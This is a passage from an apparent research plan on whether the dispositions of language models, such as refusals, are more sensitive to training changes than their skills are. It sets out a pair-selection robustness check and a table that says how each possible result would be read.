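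Finally, two teams could choose the pairs separately, one that expects an asymmetry and one that doesn't. If both sets of pairs give a ratio near 3, the choice of pairs is unlikely to explain the asymmetry. If one set gives 3 and the other 1, the skeptic is right that the result of this experiment depends on which pairs are chosen.

### Possible results

In the following table, an asymmetry means that the measured ratio is above 1.5 and its whole 95% interval is above 1. Claims about subgroups need their own direct tests. Finding a significant asymmetry for traits learned late but not for those learned early doesn't show that the two ratios differ, and assuming it does would repeat the original mistake. With ten traits of each kind per stage, one ratio would have to be about 1.9 times the other for the difference to be significant.

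| Result | Reading |
|---|---|
| Asymmetry on every scale, at both learning stages | Dispositions are more sensitive in these models, and neither the choice of scale nor recency explains it. |
| Asymmetry on one scale only | Which kind is more sensitive depends on the scale. |
| Asymmetry only for late-learned traits | Late training leaves dispositions less stable than skills, but dispositions in general are not less stable. |
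| Late-learned traits of both kinds are more sensitive, with a ratio near 1 within each stage | Recency matters, and the kind of trait does not. |
| Asymmetry only for some dispositions, such as refusals | The claim holds at most for that family and needs a new test with more of its members. |
| Asymmetry in shifts but not in spreads | Editing the data changes dispositions more, but rerunning the same recipe does not. |
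| The whole 90% interval lies between 0.67 and 1.5 | Any difference is too small to matter by the standard set in advance. |
| The interval includes both 1 and ratios well above 1.5 | The experiment has not settled the question and needs more traits. |
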